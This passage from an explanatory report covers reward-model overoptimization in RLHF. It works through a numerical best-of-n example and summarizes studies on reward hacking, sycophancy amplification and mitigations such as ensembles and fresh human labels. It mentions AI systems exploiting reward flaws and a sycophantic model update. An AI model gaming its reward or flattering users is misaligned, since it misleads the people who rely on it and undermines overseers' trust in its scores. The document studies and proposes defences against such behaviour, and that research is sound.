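First, the judge compares two systems on 50 topics, and the better system leads by 0.5 on the concept. The taste parts are new for each answer, so on one topic they shift the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Averaging over 50 topics reduces this to 1.41 / √50, or 0.2. The real lead is 2.5 times as large, so the judge ranks the two systems correctly about 99% of the time.

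Suppose a developer generates 100 answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores also have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 3.5 points above average. Only half of that gain, about 1.8 points, is improvement on the target concept, and the rest comes from picking an answer that happens to suit the judge.

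The chosen answer is still better than average, so selection has helped. Selection does harm if a few answers score highly because they suit the judge's taste but are bad enough on the concept. The last column of the table assumes that one answer in 1,000 contains something that always gets it the highest score but makes it 4 points worse than average on the concept.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain on the concept | Gain on the concept with rare bad answers |
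|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.7 |

An audit of 50 random answers would miss the bad ones 95% of the time. RLHF creates the same problem by making high-scoring answers more common, although it doesn't pick one answer from a list.

A second, held-out judge can reveal the difference. If its taste is unrelated to the first judge's, the best of 100 answers will score only 1.8 points above average with the second judge, compared with 3.5 with the first. If both judges have the same taste, both will score it 3.5 points above average, and the comparison won't reveal a problem.

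### Experiments on overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did the best-known experiments on this problem, which researchers call reward overoptimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports their finding that training a system against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stands in for human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two models' scores grew predictably with the strength of optimization. It also cites similar declines with DPO, which has no separate reward model, sometimes before the system had finished one pass through its training data.

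Optimization doesn't always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score would make them all wrong but leave the best answer unchanged. The effect on quality depends on whether the errors favor the answers that optimization selects. The paper cites work showing that quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

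*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that if a trait such as flattery is more common among high-scoring answers, optimization makes it more common overall. With gentle optimization, the shift is larger for a trait that many answers have and many lack than for a rare one. With strong optimization, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate the result and even reverse the trend.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers from the same language model, on tasks where software can check the answer. On a set of programming problems, many reward models eventually chose worse answers as the number of options grew. Disagreement about taste cannot explain this decline, because tests determined which programs were correct.

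Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer to testing human idiosyncrasies. They took texts that several people had rated, gave more weight to those that one rater scored highly, and measured how much the other raters' average rose. For gentle optimization, they showed that

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

where d measures how far the new weights have moved from equal weights. A is larger when the optimized score follows the other raters' ratings more closely, and a negative B means that the gains start to level off. In the example with equal parts concept and taste, A is 1 and B is 0, whereas a score based only on the concept would have an A of 1.41.

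Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and used them to predict the gains on the rest. A and B together predicted the gains better than A alone or the raters' reliability did, so a single correlation between two judges is not enough to predict what happens when a developer optimizes for one of them.

The tests stopped at a d of 0.10. Picking the better of two answers already corresponds to a d of about 0.19, so the tests provide no evidence about strong optimization. When the researchers trained a language model with DPO, the gain was about half what idealized reweighting would have produced, though it was measured by a reward model rather than by people.

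### Does accuracy predict the quality of the trained system?

Frick and colleagues also ran the more expensive test of training a system with each reward model and asking people to judge the results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each of nine reward models picked a winner and a lower-ranked answer, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each one's choices. Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained systems and three unmodified ones.

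The best system scored 1216 on Arena's scale and the original model scored 1178, so the best system would be expected to win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine trained systems scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Of the earlier measurements the researchers checked, the best predictor of these results was accuracy, or how often a reward model matched the human choice between two answers. Its correlation with the final scores reached 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

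Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank 20 existing chatbots and calculated Kendall's tau between that ranking and the human one. The correlation between tau and the trained systems' scores was close to zero. How well a reward model ranked chatbots was therefore a poor predictor of how well it worked in training, which supports the distinction between the two uses.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated negatively with the final scores, but the correlations are imprecise because the study used only nine reward models, all chosen for strong performance. The researchers also trained only one language model, using a method that learns from a fixed set of answers and may leave less room for overoptimization.

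The successful accuracy measure used human choices that also came from Arena, so voters on the same site supplied both the test and the final result. A reward model that had learned these voters' shared taste for formatting could have looked accurate and then trained a popular system. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human choices fell slightly, but the correlations with accuracy on checkable answers did not change.

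### Ensembles, limits and fresh labels

Developers can reduce these effects by averaging several scores, optimizing less strongly or collecting new judgments during training.

In the example with 100 answers, averaging the scores of five judges with unrelated tastes would raise the gain on the concept from 1.8 to 2.3, close to the 2.5 that a perfect score would give. But if half the variance in each judge's taste is common to all of them, five judges would raise the gain only to 2.0, and adding more could not raise it above about 2.05. Ensembles of reward models trained on one dataset are limited in the same way, because they can all learn the same bias. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) cites a study whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, averaging ratings from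 more people brought the result much closer to the population's average, while averaging ratings from more AI judges helped only modestly.

Han and Kim found a similar pattern when they accepted a conclusion only if two judges from different companies agreed. This removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each wrong about the same one pair, so requiring them to agree didn't help.

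*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests another method, which lowers the reward when it is uncertain, either because several estimates of an action's value disagree or because judges do. This cut reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, by up to 93.6%. The tests used simple grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial judges, so they provide little evidence about language models. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, and this assumption fails when judges confidently share a bias.

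Limiting optimization is simpler. In the example with rare bad answers, a developer who stopped at 100 answers would keep a gain of 1.2, while one who continued to 1,000 would do worse than with a random answer. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar purpose. But the score keeps rising in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to know when to stop.

Fresh human judgments of the trained system's own answers can provide that evidence, and training on them can correct the reward model's errors. Oko and colleagues' theory supports this, since the loss stays small when judges compare the kinds of answers the system tends to write. The new judges also need different tastes from the old ones, unlike the test users who seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
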